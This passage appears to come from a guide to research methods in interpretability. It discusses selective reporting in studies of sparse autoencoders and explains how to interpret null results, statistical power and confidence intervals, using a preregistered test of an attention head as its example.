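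Researchers who doubt SAEs can also be selective, choosing tasks on which SAEs are likely to fail, and may gain attention by doing so. The forum that published the DeepMind post featured it partly because it reported negative results. Emphasis can also mislead. Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features in artificial data. Only the body of the paper reports that the fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 percent in the same test and 99.9 percent in an easier one.

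A null result can also come from a weak experiment. In the example with 100 ideas, two of the ten true ideas gave null results. With 20 percent power, eight of them would have done so. Researchers who report a null result should therefore state how large an effect their experiment could have missed.

Suppose the preregistered test of head 4 in layer 8 gives an average effect of 0.02, far below the 0.40 needed to pass. If the 95 percent interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, the result is strong evidence against the effect the researcher predicted. If it runs from −0.50 to 0.54, the head still fails the test, but the effect could be as large as predicted. The researcher should publish either result, and in the second case the next team will know to use more sentences.
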